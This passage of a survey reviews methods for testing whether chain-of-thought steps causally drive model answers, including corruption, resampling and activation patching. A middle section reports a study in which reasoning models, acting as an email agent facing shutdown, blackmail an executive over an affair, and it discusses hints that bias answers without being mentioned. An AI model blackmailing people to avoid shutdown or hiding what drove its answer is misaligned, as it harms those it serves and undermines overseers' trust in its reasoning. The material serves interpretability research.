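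Garcia also kept the reasoning correct and made only the final line wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed it in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%. The effect may be small in today's largest models, although the models in these tests were given solutions they hadn't written.

Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to have higher scores, but later steps are also more likely to state the answer. Some of the highest scores may therefore come from the model copying the stated answer. Removing answer statements before scoring the remaining steps would show how much copying affects the scores.

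### Dependence between all the steps

A step can affect the sentences after it even if the answer stays the same. AttriCoT, a method that Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimates these effects for every pair of units. A unit can be a sentence of the question, a step of the trace or a part of the answer. The method removes units and measures how likely the model finds the original text that follows. It then fits a linear model for each later unit t:

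Lₜ = γₜ + Σᵢ βᵢₜ xᵢ

Here Lₜ is the average log probability of the tokens in unit t, and xᵢ is 1 if the earlier unit i is present and 0 if it is missing. The constant γₜ is the value when all earlier units are missing, and βᵢₜ is the importance of unit i for unit t.

A single run of the model over the text gives the log probabilities of all the later units, so a question and response with 40 units in total need only about 40 runs, one for each removal. Researchers can apply the method to open-ended traces because, like the span score of Khandoga and colleagues, it needs no predicted target.

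However, the linear model adds very little when each unit is removed only once. Without the optional penalty on large scores, the best-fitting βᵢₜ is the original log probability of unit t minus its log probability after removing unit i. The default version therefore overlooks repeated information, as other single deletions do. A second version also removes randomly chosen pairs. If it removes both of Mia's sentences about the two-hour rule, they can share the credit much as they do with Shapley values. But 40 units form 780 pairs, and this version tests only 40 of them, so it has about a 5% chance of testing the right pair.

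Wei and colleagues evaluated the scores on four reasoning models and five datasets covering maths, logic and general knowledge. They removed the highest-ranked units together and measured the fall in log probability. On GSM8K, the fall was 3% to 19% larger than with the best version of the closest existing method, which masks one sentence at a time, and much larger than when a language model ranked the units. The scores therefore predict the effects of further deletions, but nobody knows the true dependencies in these traces, so the test can't show whether the scores match them.

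A lower log probability can also have a purely linguistic cause. If an early sentence introduces a neighbour called Priya, deleting it makes a later "she" less likely, even if Priya is irrelevant to the answer.

### Measuring the margin of the answer

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. Logits can reveal changes that probabilities close to 0 or 1 would hide. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use them for a measure called Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). They corrupt one step, delete everything after it and calculate

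NLDD = 100 × (m − m′) / |m|

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, and m′ is the same margin after the edit. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50.

To compare different models, Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by a constant that reflects how widely the model's logits vary. They then divide by the original margin, which was scaled by the same constant, so the constant cancels out. Any comparability between models therefore comes from the second division.

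The experiments tested three models on 100 examples per task. One task, PrOntoQA, consists of logic puzzles about invented creatures, with rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus."

| Model | Accuracy, PrOntoQA | NLDD, PrOntoQA | NLDD, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | −52.5 | 61.5 |

Gemma's confidence in the correct answer rose after the edits to its PrOntoQA traces. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful" and conclude that Gemma had found the answer without the trace. But a change of this size shows that the edits affected the answer. TTS would count a similar change as a sign that the trace was used, because it ignores the direction of the change.

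The edit might explain the direction. One of the corruptions changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the example question asks whether Sam, who is a zumpus, is a wumpus. The correct answer is no, and the corrupted rule would give a model that used it stronger support for that answer.

Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting the later steps mixes two effects. A low value may mean that the model didn't rely on the corrupted step, or that the steps before it were already enough to reach the answer. A control that cuts the trace at the same point without corrupting the step would help separate the two effects.

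They report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the trace, after which further steps contribute little or even do harm. They define it as the position where NLDD is highest, so every trace has one, even if NLDD does not decline afterwards. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, NLDD was highest at step 16 of 16. Discarding the end of a trace on this basis would be unwise.

### Redundancy can hide real use

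*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) removes steps one at a time from the traces of four reasoning models. For every combination of model and dataset, at most 8.9% of the steps were critical. For three of the models, this share was lower on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K. The paper's explanation is that harder problems have longer traces, so each step contributes less.

These results show that a model can usually do without any one step, but not that it can do without 90% of them together. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that if a model has several independent routes to the answer, its steps would look decorative under this test even if it used all of the routes. Measured redundancy also depends on how the reasoning is divided. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), it was 0.33 for whole paragraphs,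 0.46 for numbered steps and 0.51 for sentences.

Another approach is to look for a small set of steps that is enough to reach the answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, did this for five models on maths problems that the models rarely solved without a trace. They removed steps that gave away the answer and cut the trace at the point where it first supported the answer. They then deleted further steps as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still reasonably likely for the model to write.

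Using the model's internal signals to decide which steps to delete first left between 18% and 31% of the steps on average. Deleting steps in random order left between 22% and 33%, and for one model and dataset the random order left the smaller set. This suggests that many different sets of steps can be sufficient. A step missing from one set may well belong to another, so its absence doesn't prove that the model ignored it in the original trace.

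The text after an edit can provide redundancy as well, and each way of handling it has a drawback:

| Text after the edit | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes it again | Lanham and colleagues, Tan | The model may correct the edit or recover the missing information |
| It stays the same | Wei and colleagues | Later steps may still contain the original result |
| The researcher deletes it and asks for an answer | Zhao and colleagues, Ye and colleagues | The model may copy the latest result, and it can't work anything else out in writing |

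*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's weights instead of editing the text. The adjustment makes the model less likely to write a particular step, and the step's score is how much this changes the log probability of an answer given right after the text that precedes the step. Suppressing high-scoring steps changed answers much more often than suppressing low-scoring ones. The step is absent from the text during the measurement, so the score reflects the computation that would produce the step, not whether the model later reads the written words.

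### Contradictions can create apparent use

An edit may lower the model's confidence just because the text no longer makes sense. Suppose the question mentions Mia's blue suitcase, and a researcher changes "blue" to "red" in the trace. If the contradiction lowers the probability of "three o'clock" from 0.95 to 0.85, the necessity part alone gives a TTS of at least 0.05. This is ten times the threshold for a decorative step, although the model hasn't used the colour to work out the time.

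A predicted target would prevent this mistake, but TTS and NLDD don't have one. They measure how far the model moves away from its original answer or the correct one, so a model that was merely confused by the change can score the same as one that actually used the step.

Filtering out clumsy edits helps only a little. Ye and colleagues rejected edits that changed the length by more than two tokens or made the text much less predictable, but one of their examples changes "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", which is still an obvious contradiction. A step can also seem more important just because its edit was more drastic, so *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) compares only edits of the same strength. A remaining problem is that text the model wouldn't have written itself can have weak effects, as Macar and colleagues found.

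In commonsense traces, a researcher can often avoid contradicting the question by editing a detail it leaves open. In the question about Tom, he arrives an hour late, so changing this to ten minutes in the trace would create a conflict. But the question doesn't mention a phone call, so the researcher could change "hadn't called" to "had called, and the host had promised to wait", delete everything after it in the trace and let the model continue. "Offended" should become more likely. As a control, the researcher could instead add an equally long remark about what the host had cooked. If only the phone call makes "offended" more likely, the model has probably used it.

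## Resampling the reasoning from a chosen step

An edited trace contains text that the researcher chose, so the model may react to the edit instead of using its content. *Resampling* avoids this by having the model write the replacement. The researcher cuts the trace just before a step and has the model complete the trace many times. Each continuation from the cut to the answer is a *rollout*. If the answers differ from those the model gives when the step is kept, the step probably affects the answer.

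*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applied this idea to single tokens, looking for those whose replacement greatly changes the outcome. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to whole sentences in *Thought Anchors*.

### Comparing answers with and without a sentence

Tom's trace from the dinner party begins "Guests usually expect the host to wait." To measure the importance of this sentence, a researcher would do the following:

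1. Cut the trace before the sentence and generate 100 rollouts, each of which starts with a replacement sentence.
2. Cut the trace after the sentence and generate another 100 rollouts.
3. Discard rollouts from the first set if the replacement means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets.

The rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as the rollouts that start before the next, so each cut needs only one set.

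For the third step, Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector. They counted two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors was below 0.8, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. They then compared the answers using the KL divergence. If S is the original sentence and T its replacement,

importance(S) = KL(answers when T differs from S, answers when S is kept)

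Suppose 70% of rollouts answer "yes, he would take offence" with the sentence and 40% do so without it. With natural logarithms, the importance is

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ −0.224 + 0.416 ≈ 0.19 nats

A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. If an answer appears only in the rollouts without the sentence, the formula gives infinity, so researchers have to add a small amount to each answer's count.

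Discarding the repeats makes a large difference. If half of the replacements restate the original sentence and also lead to 70% "yes", all replacements together give 55% "yes". The divergence is then only about 0.05, even though the sentence has the same effect as before.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, prefer a signed measure, the *advantage* of a step:

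advantage = P(target answer | step kept) − P(target answer | trace before the step)

They usually take the original trace's answer as the target. Unlike KL, the advantage doesn't change when probability moves between other answers. Du and colleagues keep repeats, because discarding them makes the estimate unstable when few replacements differ from the original. So in the example above, the advantage would be 15 percentage points, not 30.

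### Plans and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences into eight types, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating and expressing uncertainty.

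Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model abandoned an earlier idea, were more important than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer after each sentence instead of letting the model continue, the order changed and calculations had the largest effect. This makes sense because a model that can keep writing will often do the same calculation anyway, while a different plan may lead it to calculate something else.

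In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits, but the model first counted four for each of the five digits and got 20. The share of correct rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

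The ranking by forced answers may be more useful than the resampling ranking for finding intermediate variables. The sentence that computes the decimal value, 419,430, contains a number that later steps need. Resampling ranks sentence 13 highly because that sentence changed what the model did next, but it contains no such number.

The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues measured how much more often a later sentence, or one very like it, appeared when the earlier one was present. In a problem about page numbers, the model calculated 187 − 98 = 89. Including this calculation made the model 24 percentage points more likely to remark on how large the difference was. To test whether the model used the number, a researcher could change 89 to 3 and predict that the remark will disappear. This test would work even if the final answer stayed the same.

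Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. They found attention heads that focused on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that planned, expressed uncertainty or checked something. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, starting with these, and to 37% when they disabled the same number of mostly other heads from the same layers.

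A third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures the effect on each later one. Its results agreed only weakly with resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. However, blocking attention should mainly reveal direct effects. In the base-16 trace, it linked the sentence that computes 419,430 to two later sentences that check this number, while resampling had given more weight to the plan.

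Most steps make little difference to the answer. Du and colleagues generated 50 rollouts at each step of maths traces and looked for lasting changes of more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in Qwen3-1.7B's traces showed such a change when its built-in reasoning was off, and even fewer when it was on.

These steps are also hard to recognise by reading. In one geometry trace, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect, but the probability of the model's eventual answer rose from about 52% to 94% after a later sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying such steps, especially in correct solutions. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) also describes sharp jumps in the chance of a correct answer that are sometimes difficult to explain.

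### When a removed idea returns

If we remove the sentence about the host from Tom's trace and resample, the model might continue with his lateness and then write, "Still, a good host would have waited," which brings back the original idea.

Macar and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the trace again. They searched each new rollout for the sentence most similar to the one they had removed. If it was similar enough, they resampled from there, and they repeated this until the idea no longer appeared. The number of rounds is the *resilience* of the sentence. They then calculated a stricter measure, called counterfactual++ importance:

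importance++(S) = KL(answers when nothing from the cut onward resembles S, answers when S is kept)

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario in which a model acts as Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at five o'clock, and that Kyle is having an affair. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters or more. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

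Many of these traces contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival." These statements had little measured effect on the blackmail, though they can look like the reason for it. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, and they were the easiest type to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle to threaten him with exposure, had a larger effect. The simpler measure, which ignores whether an idea returns, had shown little difference between the types.

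With two outcomes that are about equally likely, a KL of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about 4 percentage points. Comparing two sets of 100 such rollouts would give an average KL of about 0.01 even if the sentence had no effect. The reported values are lower, probably because the outcome was almost settled at many of these points or because the calculation pooled or smoothed the counts. It seems best to read them as showing no detectable effect.

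Plans score as more important partly because of how importance is measured. A rollout that never mentions threatening Kyle will rarely end with a threat to Kyle, so requiring the idea to stay absent favours rollouts in which the model decided against blackmail, whatever caused that decision. The lower score for self-preservation is more convincing, because a model can easily write a threat without saying that it wants to survive. The labelling instructions also counted plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's score.

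Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding, not as proof that the models had no drive to preserve themselves. The model has already read about the shutdown in the emails, and this information can influence its decision without passing through a sentence about survival. All the traces also came from one scenario.

### On-policy and off-policy replacements

Resampling can also show what happens after a particular kind of step appears in a trace. Macar and colleagues wanted to know whether expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or considering an alternative would make blackmail less likely. They call an intervention *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise.

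They obtained on-policy sentences by having the model write many possible next sentences and keeping those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's trace, or taken from a different trace by the same model. They tested both kinds in the blackmail scenario and a whistleblowing scenario.

Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The difference was similar at randomly chosen positions.

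The immediate effects were less different. The table shows how often the model substantially changed its plan in the text right after the insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different trace | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

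In the blackmail scenario, the gap between handwritten and resampled sentences was less than 3 points, far smaller than the gap in final decisions. Perhaps the model departed from its plan after an off-policy sentence but later returned to it. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model ignores or overwrites text that seems irrelevant or not its own.

In maths, handwritten sentences changed the model's plan most often, and the model ignored resampled sentences more often than any other kind, in 32.3% of cases. The advantage of on-policy text may therefore depend on the task.

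The model computes each token from the text alone, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as a sampled one with identical words. The difference in their effects must come from the wording and how well it fits the context. For instance, one resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", just after the model had considered a far-fetched way to use Kyle's passcode. A sentence from another trace was only "But I'm not sure." The first is a more relevant objection and is also more likely at that point.

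Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences. These still had weaker effects than resampled ones, so choosing likely words is apparently not enough to match resampling.

The edit suggested earlier for Tom's trace says that he had called and the host had promised to wait. Before making this edit, a researcher could generate a few hundred replacements and see whether the model ever writes something similar. If it does, the model's sentence is a better choice than the handwritten one. If it never does, and the handwritten edit leaves the answer unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use this detail.

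### Transplanting a biased trace

A hint in the prompt can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave the distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 problems where a hint for a wrong answer made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

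They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of this trace and generated 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. Any remaining effect of the hint had to come from the text of the trace.

The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted part grew longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems to bias many small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Testing one sentence at a time may miss a bias that is spread over many sentences in this way.

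*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a small rerun on a personal blog, gave the same traces to two smaller models. With the whole trace in place, the share of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B. The rerun also found that the original data repeated some questions and contained only 38 different ones.

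Its most useful addition is a control that transplants traces that had reached the correct answer without a hint. These raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 91% in the DeepSeek model and from 36% to 84% in Qwen3-1.7B. A transplanted trace therefore makes a model more likely to reach the trace's conclusion, whether or not a hint biased it. When Qwen3-1.7B did not adopt the trace's conclusion, it usually already favoured a different answer. A complete trace can be expected to have a strong effect, since it will often state the answer near the end. The gradual rise in the effect before that point is better evidence that the reasoning itself carries the bias.

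### Interviews and moral judgements

The résumé study by Macar and colleagues is closer to an ordinary open-ended decision. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers chose eight résumés for which the model's answers varied, averaging 46.3% "yes".

They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, but only one rollout from each sentence. A single yes or no reveals very little about one sentence, so they grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the results. The effect of a cluster C is

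effect(C) = average of P(yes | trace up to and including s) − P(yes | trace before s)

over all sentences s in C. Averaging in this way takes far fewer rollouts than testing each sentence separately.

One of the strongest influences was a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate. Sentences like this made "yes" more likely for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the probability of "yes" by 5.9 points. Although 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no", that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Resampling handles such sentences better than the corruption tests in which a copied answer can look like reasoning.

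The smaller effects, of one or two points, may be noise. The phrase "Okay, let's see" contains no information about the candidate, yet it lowered the chance of "yes" by 1.6 and 1.2 points for two résumés and raised it by 2.0 points for another.

Macar and colleagues also report that describing a candidate as overqualified made "no" more likely. But the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" made "yes" slightly more likely for four résumés, by 1.0 to 1.3 points. This may be noise. If it isn't, the reason may be that resampling compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written at that point, and after several remarks about seniority, the alternatives may have hurt the candidate's chances more than this tentative sentence did.

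Sentences that favoured "yes" also tended to be more common for Black women than for White men, matching the direction of the bias in the decisions (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, the presence or absence of different sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's name. That estimate is only correlational, because the regression didn't use the resampled rollouts.

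Du and colleagues tested moral judgements with 100 examples from Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes with community verdicts on who was in the wrong. They found at least one consequential step in 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces. When they added a cue that suggested an answer, only 15% of traces had such a step and the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time, so the cue had mostly determined the answer before the model began to reason.

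### Settled answers, similar sentences and cost

A sentence can have no measured importance even though the model uses it. Mia's two-hour rule is probably an example, because the model can supply it again from memory. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic problems, where a step can be logically necessary but have an advantage of zero because the model reliably reproduces it.

Resampling therefore works best when the model could reach different answers. Bogdan and colleagues chose maths problems of this kind, and Macar and colleagues chose résumés the same way, so their results may not apply to questions that a model answers consistently. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) concludes that when current reasoning models decide whether to refuse a request, the trace largely rationalises a decision already evident in early representations. Resampling would find few important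 steps in such traces, but it wouldn't show whether the model ignored the reasoning or would have written equivalent reasoning each time.

The filter for similar sentences can also discard the most informative replacements. An embedding model may treat "He hadn't called" and "He had called" as similar because they share most of their words. Bogdan and colleagues set the threshold at the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different, regardless of how many really are. They also warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass the filter.

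Context can change what a sentence contributes, too. Nikankin and colleagues found that classifiers were 10% to 20% less accurate at identifying removable steps when they processed each step without the preceding text. Having a person or a language model compare the sentences in context would probably be more reliable, but it would cost more.

Resampling every sentence already takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts at 100 per sentence. If each continuation is about as long as the part it replaces, an average trace from the study by Bogdan and colleagues takes roughly 30 million tokens. The True-Thinking Score, by comparison, needs only four probability measurements per step. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring.

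### Steering without storing a value

A sentence can be important without holding a value that later computation uses. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which identifies influential sentences by the attention they receive, found that many of them plan or reflect without adding facts or calculations specific to the problem. Similarly, "But the question is whether to interview" seems to lower the standard the model applies, but it records nothing new about the candidate.

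The model's later output depends on these sentences, but resampling alone doesn't show whether a sentence is an intermediate variable, because the replacements can differ from the original in many ways.

A researcher could also group the rollouts by their first new sentence. Suppose that after the first sentence of Tom's trace, the model sometimes writes that he hadn't called and sometimes that he had texted ahead. The researcher predicts that "offended" will be more common when he had texted, then groups the rollouts by this detail to check. The grouping should use only the first new sentence, because selecting rollouts by later text would favour those already likely to reach a particular answer.

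If the prediction holds, the next step is to take one of the model's own sentences, change only whether Tom had texted, and generate new rollouts from there. A shift in the predicted direction would then be much harder to attribute to a difference in tone or a new plan.

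## Intervening on hidden states and weights

Most of the tests so far change the words of the trace, and the model may detect and correct these changes. With an open-weight model, a researcher can keep the words and change the hidden states at those words. A researcher can also change the weights, the numbers learned in training that encode facts about the world.

### How activation patching works

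*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another run and observes the effect. In an invented example, the prompt contains three facts: "The tutor of Dax is Blick", "The rival of Blick is Morv" and "The rival of Wug is Fep". Asked for the rival of Dax's tutor, the model writes:

> Step 1: Blick. Step 2: Morv. Answer: Morv.

To test the first step, a researcher would do the following:

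1. Change the first fact so that Dax's tutor is Wug, and run the model again. It now writes "Wug" in step 1.
2. Save the hidden states at "Wug" in one layer.
3. Return to the original prompt and trace, stop after "Blick", and overwrite the hidden states at that word, in the same layer, with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue.

The text still contains "Blick", but the predicted target is now Fep. If the model answers Fep, it very likely took the name from the hidden states at step 1.

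The layers above the patch compute new values from the pasted states, but the layers below it keep their original values, so later tokens can still attend to "Blick" there.

Four controls help interpret the result:

- **Random position.** The researcher pastes the same states over words outside the step. If the answer changes just as often, the step itself has no special role.
- **Norm-matched random vector.** The researcher pastes a random vector with the same norm, or length, as the original state. This shows how much any disturbance of that size would do.
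- **Patch after the answer.** This should change nothing, because the model has already written the answer. It mainly checks for mistakes in the code.
- **Patch of the source fact.** The researcher pastes the states for "Wug" over "Blick" in the prompt and has the model write the whole trace again. This estimates the largest effect the method is likely to produce.

Many patching studies have no predicted target. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, for example, measured how far the log probability of the answer fell and counted any rise as zero. Counting rises as zero means random noise produces a positive average, so their result depends entirely on the comparison with random positions.

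### Lookups with invented names

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran tests of this kind on 250 problems that required two to six lookups, or hops. The names were invented, so the models could not know the facts from training. The researchers kept only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer. The patches to the steps were made at layer 8 of 36.

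| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patching a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching the source fact | 83% |
| Patching after the answer | 0% |
| Editing the text of the step | 88.2% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report that patching a step was about 96% as effective as patching the fact behind it, though the figures in the table give 93%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the names it writes. In a control, they pasted in a name from a different problem, and the model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases.

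The effect had disappeared by layer 20, presumably because information about the name had already passed to later tokens in lower layers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that a hidden state in a very early layer still mostly identifies its token, so patching it is much like swapping the word. They therefore emphasise layer 8 over layer 4, although the success rate was slightly higher at layer 4 (78.3%).

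They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. When they matched the two tests case by case, the text edit produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than the patch. Only the text edit produced it in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The gap was largest on the easiest problems, falling from 20.2 points for two hops to 6.6 for six. They suggest that after a text edit, the model may simply be rereading its altered transcript.

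But rereading the transcript is how a model would use an intermediate variable, so an edit that produces the predicted answer is evidence of use, whether the researcher changed the text or the hidden states. The patch may also understate the model's reliance on the step, because it leaves the original name in the lower layers and cuts off part of a name when the two names differ in length. Two results support this. Text editing did better than patching the source fact, which was supposed to be the upper limit, and the patch at layer 4, which is close to swapping the word, fell about 10 points short of actually swapping it. It seems safer to treat 76.9% as an underestimate than 88.2% as an overestimate.

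Patching succeeded 75% to 79% of the time for Qwen3-4B at every number of hops, but for Qwen3-1.7B the success rate fell from 68% at two hops to 30% at six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the weaker model's steps become mere narration as problems get harder. But after a patch to the first of six steps, the model must still get five more lookups right to reach the predicted answer. Qwen3-1.7B failed to produce a usable run on more than half of the original problems, so it may often have read the new name and then made a mistake. Checking the next step as well as the final answer would show how often this happened.

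The same test could work for Mia's flight. The researcher adds to the question that her airline asks for three hours, so that the model writes "three hours" in its trace, and then pastes the states at "three" over those at "two" in the original trace. This should change the answer from three o'clock to two o'clock. Most commonsense steps are harder to patch. For example, "He hadn't called" and "he had texted ahead" have different numbers of tokens, so it isn't clear which state in one should replace which in the other.

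### Patching a trace into a direct answer

Patching can also test what a single hidden state contains. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran two models on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They then copied the hidden state of one token from the reasoning trace onto the last token of the answer-only prompt and let the model write up to 400 tokens.

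LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a trace and 8.7% without one. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems for LLaMA and 99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These include nearly all the problems on which the original trace had gone wrong, and Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the hidden states often contain enough information to solve a problem even when the trace goes wrong.

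"At least one patch" is a very lenient criterion because the researchers tested every token of the trace at every other layer, or nearly 3,000 patches for a typical LLaMA trace. If each patch had an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 95% of problems would have at least one success. Real patches are not independent, but each one starts a different attempt at the problem, and some attempts will succeed by chance, as some of 3,000 sampled traces would.

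The average success rate, which is more informative, was 31.4% in LLaMA's middle layers. On problems where the trace had given a wrong answer, an average of 12.6% of patches succeeded across all layers, and the median was 8.1%.

Success also depended on the role of the token in the trace:

| Role of the token | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Entity, such as a person or object | 36.1% | 39.6% |
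| Result of a calculation | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Punctuation | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Operand, a number that goes into a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

This is surprising, because in arithmetic the numbers are the obvious intermediate variables.

### Does the patch carry a solution?

A successful patch might carry the solution, or at least much of the work towards it. Alternatively, it might just override the instruction to answer immediately, so that the model writes out its reasoning after all. To see which was more likely, we can look at what LLaMA wrote after a patch:

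| Output after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% |
| Equations with little text | 51.8% |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the model answered immediately, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely more often than without a patch. The copied states therefore seldom contained a finished answer, though they did slightly more often towards the end of the trace, where accuracy was 15.3%.

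The differences between token roles may have a similar explanation. Patches from verbs led to full reasoning 30.4% of the time, while patches from numeric tokens led to a bare answer 69% to 81% of the time. In five of the ten examples in the paper, the output starts with the word whose state the researchers copied, as in "splitting the check means you pay 50% of the bill". The model probably begins a sentence when given a verb's state and begins with a number when given a number's state, and this prompt encourages it to treat that number as the answer. But Mehrafarin and colleagues found that numeric tokens also did worse when the model wrote full reasoning, so this can't be the whole explanation.

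They also took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each copied state with a norm-matched random vector. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of cases, so at least a fifth of these successes needed no information from the trace. The rest depended on the content of the copied state, which could have been information about the problem or a general signal to start reasoning.

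Using a state from a different problem's trace can help separate the general part of the signal from the part specific to the problem. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tested this with attention-head outputs in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Outputs from another problem's trace moved the model's answer probabilities towards those it had with reasoning, though less than outputs from the same problem's trace did. Random values did not have this effect. The signal therefore seems to be partly general and partly problem-specific. But the experiment covered only 32 problems and measured only the first token of the answer, so part of the similarity may come from the format.

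A follow-up study extended the work to 25 tasks, including StrategyQA. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, averaged the states in each trace whose patches had succeeded (c⁺) and those whose patches had failed (c⁻). They combined the averages into a direction for each question:

d ∝ c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

They then rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt to point in this direction. LLaMA's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote a trace. Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77% with a trace. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task helped neither model, which seems to rule out a general switch that turns reasoning on.

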